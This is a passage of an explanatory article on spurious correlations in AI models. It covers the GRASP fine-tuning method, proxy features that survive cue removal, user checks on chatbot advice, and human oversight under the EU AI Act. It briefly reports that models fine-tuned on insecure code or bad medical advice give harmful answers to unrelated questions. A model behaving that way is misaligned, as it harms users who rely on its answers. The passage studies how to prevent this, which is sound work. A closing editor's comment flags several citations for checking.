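GRASP, a method from Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, tries to avoid this cost by leaving existing features alone. The researchers first fine-tune a model normally and find the direction in which its parameters changed most strongly. If all the examples share an unintended feature, such as a malicious author, this direction should mostly reflect that feature. They then discard the result and train again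 from the start, removing the part of each training step that points in this direction. If *g* is the step and *d* is a direction of length 1, the new step is

*g* − (*g* · *d*)*d*.

For example, if *g* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), the new step is (0, 4). The model keeps what it had already learned along *d*, but fine-tuning adds almost nothing to it.

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When researchers used GRASP on a coding model with 32 billion parameters, the model gave no such answers in their tests and kept 98% of its performance on the coding task. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced harmful answers to about a fifth.

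GRASP relies on the unintended feature being present throughout the examples and having a stronger effect than the task. An apology in one message out of ten would probably not meet these conditions. GRASP also cannot remove a correlation the model learned in pretraining, because it only prevents fine-tuning from adding a new one.

### Why the proxies remain

Removing one cue may have little effect if other features carry the same information. In the invented training collection, smoking or drinking appeared in the notes of 90% of drug users and 10% of non-users. Suppose the developer deletes every mention of either habit. The notes still record lung and liver checks, which 80% of patients who smoke or drink have had, compared with 5% of other patients. The share of notes that mention such a check is then:

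- Drug users: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5%
- Non-users: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%

A check is therefore 5.8 times as common among drug users. A model retrained on these notes would multiply the odds of drug use by 5.8 for a check and divide them by 4 for a denial. With both, the probability is 59%, so the model would still class a patient who denies using drugs as a drug user. Deleting the original cue lowered the probability only from 69% to 59%.

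Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring medical AI safety* that several artificial neurons in a model can represent the same concept, so switching off one may leave the others working. A single neuron can also respond to unrelated concepts. In models that detect skin cancer, for example, features for the colours of a lesion may overlap with features for skin tone. Deleting those features to prevent bias could make the model worse at recognising cancer. Developers therefore need to repeat the audit after a correction, testing for likely proxies as well as the original cue.

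### What a user can do

Chatbot users can't retrain the model, but they can leave out details that shouldn't matter. The woman with the headache could omit the apology and the hint that she might sleep on it, and write, "Sudden, terrible headache since lunch, stiff neck. What should I do?" This approach has some support, because false reports of drug use became less common when Sakib and colleagues deleted mentions of alcohol from patients' notes. But a patient may leave out something important because she doesn't know it matters, so it is safer to omit apologies and guesses than symptoms.

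She could also change one detail and ask again in a new conversation, with the chatbot's memory switched off. If the advice changes, she shouldn't rely on either answer, but she learns much less if it stays the same. In the invented audit, the apology had a harmful effect on the clinic's results, yet 88% of the answers didn't change. Researchers have used this test on many models, but there is little evidence of how well it works for individual users. The test is also unsuitable for emergencies, so with these symptoms she should get medical help immediately instead.

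For less urgent questions, a user can allow the answer "cannot tell" and ask what information is missing. The model then doesn't have to guess, but the main experiments on semantic leakage did not offer that choice, so its effect on leakage is unknown. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant details has had inconsistent results. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, asking GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before it answered raised its accuracy on the misleading questions from 16% to 42%, while guessing would have scored 41%.

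Better evidence supports forming a view before reading the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs that make people think before accepting a computer's suggestion, including one that asks for their own decision first. In the 199-person experiment, people who used these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received only suggestions with explanations. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so few people may adopt the habit voluntarily. The suggestions came from a simulated system and concerned food, so the benefit may differ for a chatbot's medical or legal advice.

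The most useful check is to consult a source that does not depend on the model, such as a medical helpline or a court's own database. A second chatbot is a weaker check because it may have learned the same shortcut. For example, four chatbots from different companies all told the same man to walk to the car wash. Links in the chatbot's answer can help if the user opens them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants relied less on wrong answers when those answers came with sources.

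### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many programs for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, but not normally a general chatbot that someone asks about a headache at home. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

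These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

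One objection to human oversight is that it achieves little if reviewers defer to the machine. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also warned that a reviewer's presence can make a faulty system seem acceptable. The experiments on reliance support his first point. Requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias is also a limited safeguard, since faulty suggestions still misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically.

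One reply is that working conditions affect how much people defer. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice about twice as often when they had rewards and feedback, but still followed more than half of it. Another is that the Act does not rely on reviewers alone, but also requires developers to examine their training data for bias and meet accuracy standards.

Green proposes that an institution should have to show that oversight works before it uses the system. An employer could do this by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong with real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the reviewers reject. But this test would not reveal a bias among equally qualified applicants. The employer would need to compare many matched applications to find that, as in a counterfactual audit.

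<!-- Note for the editor: none of the pages supplied covers the EU AI Act, Green (2022), Buçinca et al. (2021), the effect of sources in Fostering Appropriate Reliance, or the below-2.5% figure from Karvonen and Marks. These are from memory and should be checked. The postponement dates come from the background summary; which date applies to which kind of system is from memory. -->
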